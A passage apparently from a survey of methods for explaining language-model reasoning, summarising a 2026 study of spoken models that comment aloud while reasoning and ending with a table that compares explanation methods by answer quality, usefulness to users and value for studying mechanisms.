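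*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "think aloud" from Ericsson and Simon but uses it for remarks meant to keep a listener informed. While the main model reasons in text, a smaller one makes short comments on how the reasoning is progressing. On spoken mathematics problems, the system scored 87.6 per cent, compared with 88.5 for a version that reasoned in silence first and 74.5 for one that answered directly. Silence while the model reasoned fell from 12.8 seconds to 0.4, but letting a remark finish could delay the answer, by 4.3 seconds on average. In a blind comparison on 50 problems, listeners preferred the system to a silent version 85 per cent of the time.

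These remarks are only partly summaries. The system makes the first one before it has done any reasoning, so it can only restate the task or announce a plan. In one example, the system said it would first define its variables, but it never defined them in its written reasoning. Later remarks draw on the reasoning so far. The system also adds all its remarks to the main model's input before the final response, to keep the response consistent with them, so an early remark could influence the conclusion.

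### Choosing a method for a purpose

A method that improves a model's answers may explain them poorly, and an explanation that helps a user may be weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. To study how the model reaches its answers, researchers would still need to combine any of these methods with controlled changes to the input or with tools such as probes, attribution graphs and concept injection.

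| Method | Better answers | Explanation to a user | Study of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions after the answer | No gain | Easy to follow, but possibly reconstructed | Weak alone; more useful when the experimenter knows what influenced the answer |
| Separate subquestions | Some gain, at the cost of extra calls | Users can check each part on its own | Shows how the parts affect the answer, but not why the model chose them |
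| Code or formal logic | Large gain on calculation | Exact, for someone who can read it | Settles how the answer follows from the code, but not how the model wrote the code |
| Latent reasoning | Better than no reasoning, but usually behind written reasoning on school arithmetic | None without a decoder | Allows experimenters to swap thoughts, but they need other tools to interpret them |
| Separate spoken remarks | Close to the written reasoning behind them | Short and quick, but selective | Little value; the written reasoning is better evidence |
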